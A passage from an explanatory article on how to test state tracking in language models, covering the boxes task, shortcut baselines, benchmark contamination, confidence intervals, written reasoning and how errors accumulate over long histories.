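5. Ask about every box at the start and again after every operation. Each question consists of the story so far and an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 3 contains". Seven boxes at 13 points in the story make 91 questions.
6. Repeat this for 2,200 scenarios, which gives 200,200 questions. Kim and Schuster used 990 scenarios for training, 220 for development and 990 for testing.

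An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others, in any order.

To prevent slot-filling, Kim and Schuster computed a *signature* for each opening state, which lists the number of objects in each box. If Box 0 holds two objects and every other box holds one, the signature is 2111111. They then made sure that no signature appeared in both the training and test data, so no test opening was a training opening with different nouns. With zero to three objects per box, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible signatures. The check covers only the opening, so a sentence such as "Remove the cup from Box 3" can still appear in both sets with a different noun.

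### Three variants

The base version does not fully meet the requirements. Each move overwrites an object's location, so a single sentence still gives the new one. The worked examples in the prompt also use the same phrasing as the test. Kim and Schuster therefore made three variants.

| Version | What changes | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Base | | "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3." |
| AltForms | The examples and the test use different nouns and phrasing | "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C." |
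| MoveContents | A new operation does not name the objects it moves | "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6." |
| AmbiRef | Several objects share a noun, and the text often omits the adjective that tells them apart | "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6." |

In AltForms, the two phrasings share only the words "the" and "into". The worked examples might describe biscotti and furbies in lettered containers, while the test describes ordinary objects in numbered boxes.

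In MoveContents, the reader has to know what Box 2 holds at that moment. The task is also harder in the sense of the previous section, because a series of such moves can swap the contents of two boxes using an empty third box, just as StateBench swaps two variables using a temporary one. Few random stories with 12 operations will contain many of these swaps, but the base version can express them only by naming the objects.

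AmbiRef might place a red guitar in Box 0 and a blue one in Box 2. The example sentence can leave out "blue" because Box 2 contains only one guitar, but the correct answer for Box 6 must include it. Repeated nouns also help detect models that remove objects globally. Tang and colleagues point out that such a model still gives right answers in the base version, where every object is unique.

### The original results

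Kim and Schuster ran their GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 experiments in January 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The prompt contained two worked examples and then a new story. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and two versions of Flan-T5, a much smaller open model from Google, mostly repeated the boxes' starting contents. Flan-T5 was right about almost none of the boxes whose contents had changed. GPT-3 had trouble even with boxes whose final contents matched their starting contents, and its accuracy on these boxes dropped steeply as more operations affected them.

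OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, did better. Its accuracy also fell with each additional operation on a box, but after seven operations it was still right more than 25% of the time. Changing the phrasing between the examples and the test (AltForms) barely lowered its accuracy. On MoveContents and AmbiRef, it started well but soon approached the score of a baseline that picked up to three objects at random from those mentioned with the box. GPT-4 did considerably better on the base version and on both of these variants, though its accuracy also fell as operations accumulated.

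The AltForms result is good evidence that text-davinci-003 had not just picked up a phrasing from the examples. The failures of GPT-3 and Flan-T5 are harder to interpret, because the format may have encouraged them to copy. One of the two worked examples contained no operations, so its correct answer repeated the opening word for word. The question also used the same wording as the opening. If a story begins "Box 1 contains the apple" and ends "Box 1 contains the", a model that copies what followed the phrase the first time will answer "apple".

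### Later models and a cue in the scoring

Tang and colleagues changed the wording to stop this kind of copying. In their openings, the object comes before the box ("The apple is in Box 1"), while the question still begins with the box. Given two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, answered this version correctly 91.3% of the time after one operation on the box and 57.3% after seven. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023, partly because each box starts with one object on average instead of two. They also depend heavily on the prompt. The same model scored 28.8% after one operation when it had to complete the text without examples or instructions.

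Current frontier models would probably do better, since the four tested in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* handled overwrites well even in much longer texts.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, still tests small models on the boxes task. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the task among the tests in the official 2026 evaluation. The evaluation computes the probability the model assigns to each of several ready-made answers and takes the most probable as the model's choice, so the model does not write an answer itself.

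This scoring introduced a new surface cue. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, found that masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, scored about 42% before any training. That is far above chance for this kind of evaluation, and Bylinina attributes it to the length of the answers and the frequency of their words. Throughout training, the models scored lowest on questions with no operations, which need only recall, and highest on questions with five operations. If the models had been tracking the objects, the order should have been reversed.

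Three competition models in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) scored between 43.6% and 44.2% on the task, and the organizers' baseline scored 40.0%. The comparison is only suggestive because these networks differ from Bylinina's, but scores so close to that of an untrained network are very weak evidence of tracking. Bylinina recommends running every multiple-choice test on an untrained network first, which takes little time and would have exposed the problem.

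### Does training on code help?

To explain the contrast between GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models. The three with substantial code in their training did better than the three trained mainly on prose. One of the code-trained models, code-davinci-002, had no additional training on human feedback, so feedback could not explain the difference. Code seemed a plausible cause because writing working programs requires keeping track of variables.

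Because OpenAI had published little about how its models differed, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared open base models with versions of them trained further on code. They used the base version of the boxes task. Code Llama, trained on 500 billion additional tokens, clearly outperformed Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder, trained on 2 trillion, clearly outperformed DeepSeek. The gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma. Code Llama 70B with instruction tuning had the best result, 64.9% on boxes that at least one operation had affected.

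Additional training on mathematics made little difference. Llemma 34B, a version of Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9% on affected boxes, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. But some of the mathematical datasets were much smaller than the code datasets, so the experiment does not show that training on code helps more than training on the same number of tokens of mathematics.

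The pairs show that a large amount of further training on code improves performance on this task, but not that code is necessary or that it helps more than other text would have. Testing that would require comparing each code model with a model given equally long additional training on prose.

### The objection that the boxes are a puzzle

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) ask whether training on code helps models with tracking or only with the format of the test. The test's list of numbered boxes followed by terse commands looks more like a program than a story, and they think most people would need pen and paper to follow it. When they used short stories about someone tidying a room, a model with only 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy. They acknowledge that this does not settle the role of code, because both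 model families they used to study the effect of size had some code in their training data.

Kim and Schuster preferred the boxes for several reasons. Someone who can track objects should be able to do so whether the text is about beakers, recipes or boxes, so artificial wording does not by itself make a test unfair. Natural text also lets a model guess answers from common associations, such as eggs being in a bowl. Finally, the boxes require fewer other skills than the beakers, because a reader does not have to add up units of liquid or know that red and green mix to brown.

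Kim and Schuster also anticipated the objection that the task demands too much memory. Few people could keep track of seven boxes after hearing a story once, but a transformer can look back at every word of the text. A fair human comparison would therefore let people reread the story. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with the task when they could reread the story, although they did not test other people.

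These are good reasons to use the boxes to test whether a model can combine a series of explicit changes, but weaker reasons to conclude from a low score that it cannot follow a story. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that a model might fail because it lacks some other ability, such as interpreting sentences compositionally. A tester who wants to make claims about stories needs a test that contains stories, and must do the extra work of removing their surface cues.

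### Leaked questions and familiar templates

Careful wording also stops helping once a model has trained on the test. This problem, *contamination*, takes two forms. The training data may include the test question, or a close copy, with its answer. Or it may include many questions built from the same template, but not the test question itself.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for benchmark problems. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this. The researchers also looked for *semantic duplicates*, which pose the same problem in different words or contain what is needed to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set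 of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

Developers usually remove leaked questions by searching for long strings that also occur in the test. This works poorly on reworded questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several companies' published filters to the duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

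They then measured the effect of a familiar template by training Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on new versions of the questions raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. Random guessing would get about 24% on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement.

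A few duplicates are enough to produce the effect. With four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, which the researchers estimate is a realistic rate, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models did after clean training. But the effect varies between tests. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not improve ZebraLogic scores at all. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model had apparently learned something more widely useful than the template.

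### What each remedy leaves open

The simplest remedy is to generate fresh questions. Even with only one object in each of the seven boxes, 100 nouns allow about 80 trillion openings, so a new random story is almost certainly not in any training set. A tester can also generate the questions after the model's release. Fresh questions deal with leaks, but they use the same templates, which anyone can learn from the published program.

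If questions are hard to replace, testers can keep web scrapers from reading them by publishing them in an encrypted archive or not publishing them at all. This protection ends when someone posts the decrypted questions. Testing a company's model over the internet also sends the questions to that company, as happened when Kim and Schuster ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers. Most papers also print a few sample questions, which reveal the template even if the rest remain secret.

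Invented words remove associations between particular objects and places. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced "ring" and "key" in their stories with "rint" and "kel", and in another version used unlikely objects such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned the stories with invented words a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the ordinary ones, yet their accuracy on the two stayed within three percentage points. This is strong evidence that they were not guessing from where objects are usually found. But only the nouns changed, so a model that had learned the template could still use it. Invented words can also cause difficulties unrelated to tracking, because they are usually split into several tokens. Each of the 100 nouns in the boxes task is a single token for the models that Tang and colleagues tested.

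Another approach is to use source material from after the model's training, such as recent news stories or changes to a software project. The model cannot have memorized text that did not exist yet. However, new text can restate an old problem, and the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found show how common this is. The material is also useful only for a while, since the next model may train on it. For state tracking, someone also has to work out the correct state at each point, whereas a program that generates box problems can record it automatically. They must then check that a model could not guess the state from ordinary knowledge.

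Even with these remedies, a model may still have trained on the same kind of generated puzzle. A program that produces endless new questions and checks the answers automatically is as well suited to training as to testing. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes several public collections made for training, including Reasoning Gym and SynLogic. *RLVE* (2025) adds 400 more generators for reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, the model sorts a list in order to learn to work through the steps itself, even though a sorting program would be faster and more reliable. Following a long series of updates without running a program is much the same exercise.

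Such training may teach real state tracking or only a procedure that works for one format. Kim and Schuster saw some of both when they trained T5, the small model on which Flan-T5 is based. After one pass through the 90,090 training questions, T5 was almost perfect on new stories in the same format, and unfamiliar nouns made little difference. The same network trained from random weights learned little except to answer that boxes were empty, so T5's earlier training on ordinary text had helped.

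T5 had more trouble with other changes. After training on stories with at most two operations, it was right just over 45% of the time on longer ones. When the test stories were phrased differently from the training stories, its accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the random baseline. When both the phrasing and the length changed, it did no better than the baseline. Testing only on new stories in the training format would not have revealed these weaknesses.

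Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field alongside the main one, and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. For the boxes, the second test could present the same series of updates in a format that the public generators do not produce. A large drop in score would suggest that the model's skill depends on the format. If the score does not drop, the model may have a general skill, or its training may have included the second format too. Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data to check.

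## Calculating what can be scored without tracking

Shortcuts are easier to check for than leaked questions, because anyone who has a test's questions and answers can measure how well a shortcut does on them. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the shortcuts that might work, such as repeating the starting state, naming the last thing mentioned or always giving the most common answer.
2. Write each one as a short program and score it on the actual questions. Its score is a baseline.
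3. Separate the questions that at least one shortcut gets right from those that none of them does.
4. Report the model's accuracy on both groups, and how many questions each contains.

Yen and colleagues made naive baselines a design requirement for LEAPS. But a baseline score alone can mislead, because two equal scores may come from correct answers to different questions. The last two steps address this.

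### The beaker study, recalculated

Kim and Schuster re-examined the beaker study from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). That study used a probe to predict the contents of every beaker from the activations of two language models, BART and T5, after each instruction in the Alchemy dataset. The probe was correct for 75.0% of the beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. The paper also reported that repeating the starting state would score 62.7%. The lead of 12 to 13 points looked like evidence that the models had updated their representations of at least some of the beakers.

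Kim and Schuster then checked which beakers the probe had got right. Besides the 62.7% that matched their starting state, another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty, often because of a "drain" instruction. They called these two groups trivial. Together they make up 87.6% of the questions, leaving 12.4% that require following the changes. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial questions and 3.1% of the others. Weighting each accuracy by its share of the questions gives the overall score:

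0.876 × 0.868 + 0.124 × 0.031 = 0.760 + 0.004 = 0.764

This is about 76%, within a point of the published figure for T5. If the probe had been wrong on every non-trivial beaker, its score would have fallen by only 0.4 points. A program that answered "empty" after an emptying instruction and otherwise repeated the starting state could score up to 87.6%, well above the probe's score.

Li and colleagues also found that the probe got all seven beakers right for 14.3% of states with T5, while repeating the starting state scored 0.0%. This result is weaker evidence of tracking than it seems. If the 3.1% applies to T5, the probe read an average of only 7 × 0.124 × 0.031 = 0.027 non-trivial beakers correctly per state, so at most 2.7% of states can contain a correctly read non-trivial beaker. At least 11.6 of the 14.3 percentage points therefore come from states in which every beaker was either unchanged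 or empty.

None of this proves that the models could not track the beakers. The non-trivial questions are also the hardest, since many need the arithmetic and knowledge of colours that the boxes task avoids. The probe read each beaker's state only from the model's representations of the words in its opening description, so it would have missed information stored elsewhere. Kim and Schuster left open whether the models or the set-up caused the failure.

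The same shortcut weakens the evidence from an intervention in the study. Li and colleagues took T5's activations for a beaker that had just been drained and copied them into a story in which a different beaker had been drained. After this change, 75.4% of the next instructions T5 wrote were consistent with both beakers being empty, up from 37.9%. Kim and Schuster point out that the copied activations always came from a story with a "drain" instruction, so the result may show only that this word had affected the activations. To show that the activations contain the beaker's actual state, the experiment would need instructions whose wording does not reveal that state.

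The probe's result is somewhat more convincing on a second dataset, from the text game TextWorld. The probe scored 96.9% there, and Kim and Schuster calculated that always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%. The probe therefore made almost three quarters fewer errors than that baseline, although a better shortcut might also make fewer.

A model can also tie with a baseline and still have the ability being tested. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested models on finding the first faulty step in the log of an AI agent's failed run. GPT-4.1 and a simple word classifier that read one step at a time each got 82 of 163 logs right. But both were right on only 36 of the same logs, and GPT-4.1 got 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed (57%). Judged by overall scores alone, GPT-4.1 would have seemed to do nothing beyond reading steps in isolation.

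### A ball under five cups

For some tasks, a tester can calculate the baseline before writing any questions. Suppose a ball is under one of five numbered cups, and at each step someone swaps whatever is under two randomly chosen cups. A model that ignores the swaps could always name the starting cup.

Of the ten possible pairs, four include the cup that hides the ball, so the ball stays put with probability 0.6. If the ball has left its starting cup, one pair in ten brings it back. Writing p(n) for the probability that the ball is under its starting cup after n swaps, this gives

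p(n + 1) = 0.6 × p(n) + 0.1 × (1 − p(n)) = 0.1 + 0.5 × p(n)

and, since p(0) = 1,

p(n) = 1/5 + 4/5 × (1/2)ⁿ

The lazy model is right 60% of the time after one swap, 40% after two and 30% after three, gradually approaching the 20% expected from guessing. A score of 40% on stories with two swaps is therefore no evidence of tracking.

A slightly better rule follows the first swap that moves the ball and ignores the rest. It scores 84% after two swaps and 66% after three. The table gives the accuracy of both rules, first by the total number of swaps and then by the number of swaps that move the ball.

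| Number of swaps | Starting cup, by total swaps | Starting cup, by swaps that move the ball | First move only, by total swaps | First move only, by swaps that move the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 84% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 19% | 66% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 52% | 19% |
| 5 | 22.5% | 20% | 41% | 20% |

Counting all swaps makes both rules look better than they are, because many swaps don't move the ball. After three swaps, the ball has not moved in 22% of stories. If the tester counts only the swaps that move the ball, naming the starting cup fails from the first move on, and following one move fails from the second. In general, a rule that follows the first k moves is right on every question with k moves or fewer. To show that a model can combine three updates, a tester therefore needs questions in which at least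 three swaps move the ball, however many other swaps the story contains.

Adding cups can make the shortcut of naming the starting cup more successful. With ten cups, it is right 52% of the time after three swaps. With three cups, its accuracy drops to one in three after a single swap and stays there. The stateless control in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* behaved as this calculation predicts, scoring between 29% and 40% at every depth from one to ten on stories about three people trading what they held.

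In another task from that paper, people standing in a line swap places, and the model has to say whether one of them is now to the left or right of another. The researchers expected five people to be harder than three, but accuracy didn't drop. They suspected that with five people, more of the questions were about pairs whose order had never changed, so they also wrote a version that asked only about pairs whose order had changed. A program that always gives the starting order would get every question in this version wrong, but one that always reverses it would score 100%. It would be safer for the starting order to give the right answer about as often as guessing does, which is half the time when there are two options.

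### Damaging the input

A tester can also look for shortcuts by removing or scrambling part of the text and scoring the answers against the original key.

| Change to the text | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Remove all the updates | The starting state often gives the answer |
| Shuffle the updates | Their order matters little |
| Keep only the question | Its wording, or the most common answer, is enough |
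| Keep only the question and the last update | The end of the story is enough |

A model that tracks state perfectly can still score high on shuffled updates, because shuffling doesn't always change the answer. Additions give the same total in any order, and if a program assigns four different values to x, a random shuffle leaves the same assignment last one time in four. The tester should therefore first calculate how often the shuffled text still leads to the original answer. Shuffling can also produce impossible stories, such as one in which someone takes a key out of a box before anyone has put it there.

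There are two ways to run these tests. Giving damaged text to the model under test shows whether that model needs the missing part. Training a new model on damaged questions and their answers shows whether the remaining text contains enough information to predict the answers, even if no existing model has learned to use it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends the second method, applied to the test set itself. The designer splits the questions into several parts, trains a model on all but one and scores it on the part left out, repeating this until every part has been left out once. The paper applied this to tests about images, with the images removed. On two tests built from templates, a language model trained this way scored 17.9 and 13.1 points higher than it had without this training. The method also scores how easy each question is to guess, so the designer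 can find and fix the worst ones.

### Audits of bAbI and false-belief stories

Damaged input exposed problems in bAbI, a widely used set of 20 tasks made of short generated stories. In some tasks, people carry objects between rooms, and the questions are about where things are. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained a neural network on the full stories and questions, then trained it again with each question replaced by a random one but the correct answer left unchanged.

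On the second task, the network scored 100% with the real questions and 86% with random ones. On the third, it scored 39% with the real questions and 60% with random ones. Raising the 39% to 55% would look like a large improvement but would still be below what the network scored without knowing the question. Given only the story, the network scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On task 18, it scored 91% given only the question and 93% given both the story and the question.

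Kaushik and Lipton also ran a last-sentence test on a different dataset, in which the model reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a name, the model scored 22.8% with only the last of the 20 sentences and 22.6% with all 20. For common nouns, adding the earlier sentences raised accuracy from 24.8% to 31.6%.

In false-belief stories, the state also includes what each character has seen. Anna puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, then Ben moves it to a box. Anna will look in the drawer, but a reader who tracks only the toy will expect her to look in the box. Questions can also be nested, as in "Where does Ben think Anna will look?"

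In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited eight datasets that test understanding of other minds, most of them with questions of this kind. They showed a language model a small, varied sample of each dataset and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They wrote each suggestion as a program and scored it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer by a statistically significant margin of at least 20 points. They also measured how well simple features, such as the length of an option, predicted the correct answer. Four of the eight datasets had serious shortcuts.

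The worst dataset was Hi-ToM, which contains deeply nested questions. Giving the object's location when the outermost character left the scene was right 95% of the time, and 99% on questions with three or four levels of nesting. ExploreToM had two main shortcuts. For questions about rooms, which make up 58% of the data, naming the only or most prominent room mentioned was right 98% of the time. For the other 42%, naming the last container mentioned was right 72% of the time. Together, the two shortcuts were right 87% of the time (0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.87), and a third rule raised this to 91%.

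Models can learn these rules in training. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62% to between 94% and 96% after training on ExploreToM, but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM has its own shortcut, so it is a poor measure of general skill, but the drop shows that the gain did not carry over to Hi-ToM.

The 20-point threshold is lenient. A rule that raised accuracy from 25% to 44% would not count as a shortcut, even though it would inflate a reported score by 19 points. For a single test, publishing the score of every rule and letting readers judge is better.

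### Reporting by relevant updates, with enough questions

Overall accuracy mixes easy and hard questions in proportions that depend on the generator. In the boxes task, each operation affects at most two of the seven boxes, so 12 operations affect each box at most 3.4 times on average, and questions about boxes with seven relevant operations are rare. Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy separately for each number of operations affecting the box. They also separated boxes whose contents had changed from boxes that ended as they began. An overall average would have hidden how often Flan-T5 repeated the starting contents.

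Tang and colleagues group their results in the same way, counting only operations that target the box in the question. This works when every operation names the objects it moves. If the story includes "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", earlier changes to Box 2 also affect the answer for Box 6, so the tester has to count those too.

Dividing the questions into groups leaves fewer in each, so each group's accuracy is measured less precisely. If a model gets 25 of 50 questions right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 37% to 63%. To narrow the interval to five points either way, the tester needs about 385 questions in each group.

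*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* used 50 stories for each experiment and gave no confidence intervals. Its results for Llama 3 8B show why the intervals matter. When the model had to say what someone was holding without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 32% after eight swaps to 54% after nine, then fell to 36% after ten. The intervals for the first two scores overlap, at roughly 21% to 46% and 40% to 67%. A few jumps of this size are likely to occur by chance in a table with over 300 scores, so this one is no reason to think that the model handles nine swaps better than eight.

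The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which takes 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, works badly for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it and finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, also perform poorly. If a model gets all 50 questions right, both methods give an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that takes one line of code, runs from 93% to 100%.

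These formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but a generator often writes many questions about the same story. One of Kim and Schuster's test sets has 5,012 questions from 491 stories. If a model misreads an early sentence, it may get several of that story's questions wrong, so the set provides less evidence than 5,012 questions about separate stories would. A tester can ask one question per story, or calculate the interval with a method that treats each story as a unit.

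### What baselines cannot rule out

A baseline tests only for a shortcut that someone has thought of. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that only the two words together identified the answer. A model given only one sentence could do no better than chance on the codes, while a model given both could get every answer right from the codes alone.

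They found a weaker form of this problem in the original data. A model that read only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Giving it the last noun of the first sentence as well raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the questions that had seemed to require both sentences. The cup task has the same weakness. A tester who calculated a score from the starting cup alone would report a baseline of 30% after three swaps and miss the rule that scores 66% by combining the starting cup with a single swap.

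Deleting every question that a baseline can solve doesn't guarantee a good test either. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a collection of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model, soon solved it easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering may make questions only hard enough to defeat the classifiers used.

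The existence of a shortcut also doesn't prove that a particular model uses it. In one set of agent logs that Xu and Gao examined, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. They added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved this cue but left the error where it was. GPT-4.1, which had scored 58.8%, lost only 4.2 points, and it never switched from a correct answer to the new last step. Models Xu and Gao had trained on these logs had scored at least 99.7% and lost between 31 and 99 points.

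## Setting the conditions: written reasoning, length, wording and scoring

A model's score depends on what the tester lets it do before answering, even on questions that no known shortcut can answer. Suppose the question is which of five cups hides a ball after 20 swaps. The tester can make the model name the cup at once, let it write out its reasoning first, or let it write and run a program. A model might score 95% in all three conditions, but the scores would support different claims.

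| Condition | Where the running state can be | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | In the model's activations | The accuracy claim, and the same-state claim if different histories with the same final state get the same answers |
| Written reasoning | In the text the model writes | The same two claims, but about the model together with its notes |
| Running code | In the program's memory | The accuracy claim, but about the model together with the program |

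The single pass is the best condition for investigating the internal-state claim, which needs evidence beyond scores, because the model can combine the updates only in its activations. With written reasoning, the activations may never have to handle more than one update at a time. When a program does the tracking, the model only has to translate the story into code. A correct program gives the same answer whenever the state is the same, so we then learn little about the model from whether it passes the same-state check.

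The best condition depends on the purpose of the test. A test for choosing a coding agent should let the agent run code, since it will be able to do so in actual use. A test of whether a network can combine updates internally should allow neither code nor notes.

### With and without written reasoning

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* compared answers with and without written reasoning on three tasks. Two are the swapping tasks described earlier (places in a line and things held). In the third, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. The table gives accuracy after ten updates, first without a request for reasoning and then with one.

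| Model | Places in a line | Things held | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% → 52% | 36% → 34% | 66% → 52% |
| Mixtral | 40% → 41% | 42% → 38% | 41% → 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% → 84% | 24% → 62% | 68% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 98% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 50% |

These models are now old, and with 50 stories per score, differences of a few points mean little. But Llama 3 70B's gains from written reasoning are large enough to be clear. Without written reasoning, it scored close to chance on both swapping tasks, so a tester who used only that condition would have concluded that it could not follow swaps.

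Mixtral improved only on the lights task, which is easier because each switch sets a light to a fixed value, so the last relevant press gives the answer. The prompts also differed, so "with written reasoning" can mean quite different things. The worked example for the lights went through the presses one by one, while the examples for the other tasks only stated where everyone or everything ended up.

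GPT-4o's scores without a request for reasoning do not measure what it could do in a single pass, because it apparently reasoned in writing anyway. Its answers grew longer as the number of updates rose, with a correlation of 0.85 when the prompt did not ask for reasoning and 0.91 when it did. In a strict single-pass test, the answer should be a single token and the first thing the model writes, because a longer answer gives the model extra passes. For example, a model listing the contents of seven boxes can work on Box 2 after it has written down the contents of Box 1.

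Models also do not always go through the states in order when they write out their reasoning. They did better when the people in the line moved by a number of steps ("moves 5 units to the left") instead of swapping places. In their answers, they often added up all of one person's moves, which would not work for swaps.

More recent evidence is mixed. He et al. (2026) found that Qwen3-32B could barely follow four updates without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so results from older models are a poor guide to what current models can do without it.

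### How errors add up over long histories

If a model applies each update correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, then its probability of completing n updates without an error is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 updates without an error. To have a 50% chance of completing 1,000, it needs about 99.93% accuracy per step.

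*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) inverts this calculation to find how many steps a model can complete with a given success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). The last column below gives this number for s = 50%.

| Accuracy per step | No error in 10 steps | No error in 100 steps | No error in 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 |
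| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Accuracy can therefore fall with length even when a model is tracking state. In the game with five cups, a model that followed each swap with 99% reliability would name the right cup about 43% of the time after 100 swaps, assuming that each mistake puts the ball under a random wrong cup. Its chance of making no mistakes is about 37%, but a second mistake sometimes cancels the first. A model that always named the starting cup would be right 22.5% of the time after five swaps. If the error rate per update is constant, the probability of an error-free run falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas a shortcut usually fails after a few relevant updates.

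The effect of length also depends on the kind of update. If a program only overwrites variables, a mistake about x disappears the next time the program writes to x, so accuracy need not fall as the program gets longer. With swaps, a misplaced object stays misplaced, because later swaps move the mistake without correcting it.

### Error rates that change along the way

The formula is only a starting point, because real error rates are often not constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names a word from the list, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Each total stays in the conversation, so the model never has to work out a hidden state. The test measures how reliably the model repeats the same simple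 update.

Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy would have stayed the same across turns if the error rate were constant, but it fell over time.

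To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Mistakes in their own earlier answers apparently made new ones more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns helped the models without written reasoning, since they need only the latest total to continue.

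In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues had the user name many words in one turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model handled more than six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Because additions can be done in any order, a network could in principle do them all in parallel. The researchers therefore added a version in which the model multiplies 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices, but this is weak evidence about tracking because a single product already takes eight multiplications and four additions.

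Errors can also cluster at particular steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers start on either side of a gap and must change sides by sliding and jumping. It put the full solution strategy in the prompt and asked for each move in a separate call that contained only the current position. Models made almost no errors at most steps, but at a few they were wrong more than half the time. The hard steps differed between models.

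Taking the most common of several answers does not help at such a step, because that answer is wrong. With this kind of voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour in 96% of runs, but it never solved the 255-move puzzle with 15. A constant error rate could not produce that result. A tester who had tried only one size would have drawn the wrong conclusion about length.

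### Counting until the model fails

Most tests have a fixed maximum length, so they may never reach the length at which a strong model fails. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) instead raises the length until the model fails. The model must count a row of identical letters ("a, a, a, …") without using tools.

The test starts with 16 rows of letters and a target length of 32. Each row's length is random, within 20% of the target, so that a model can't pass by repeating one plausible number. If the model's average error is below 5% of the target length, the next rows are longer. Once the model fails, the program narrows down the limit by trying lengths between the last success and the first failure.

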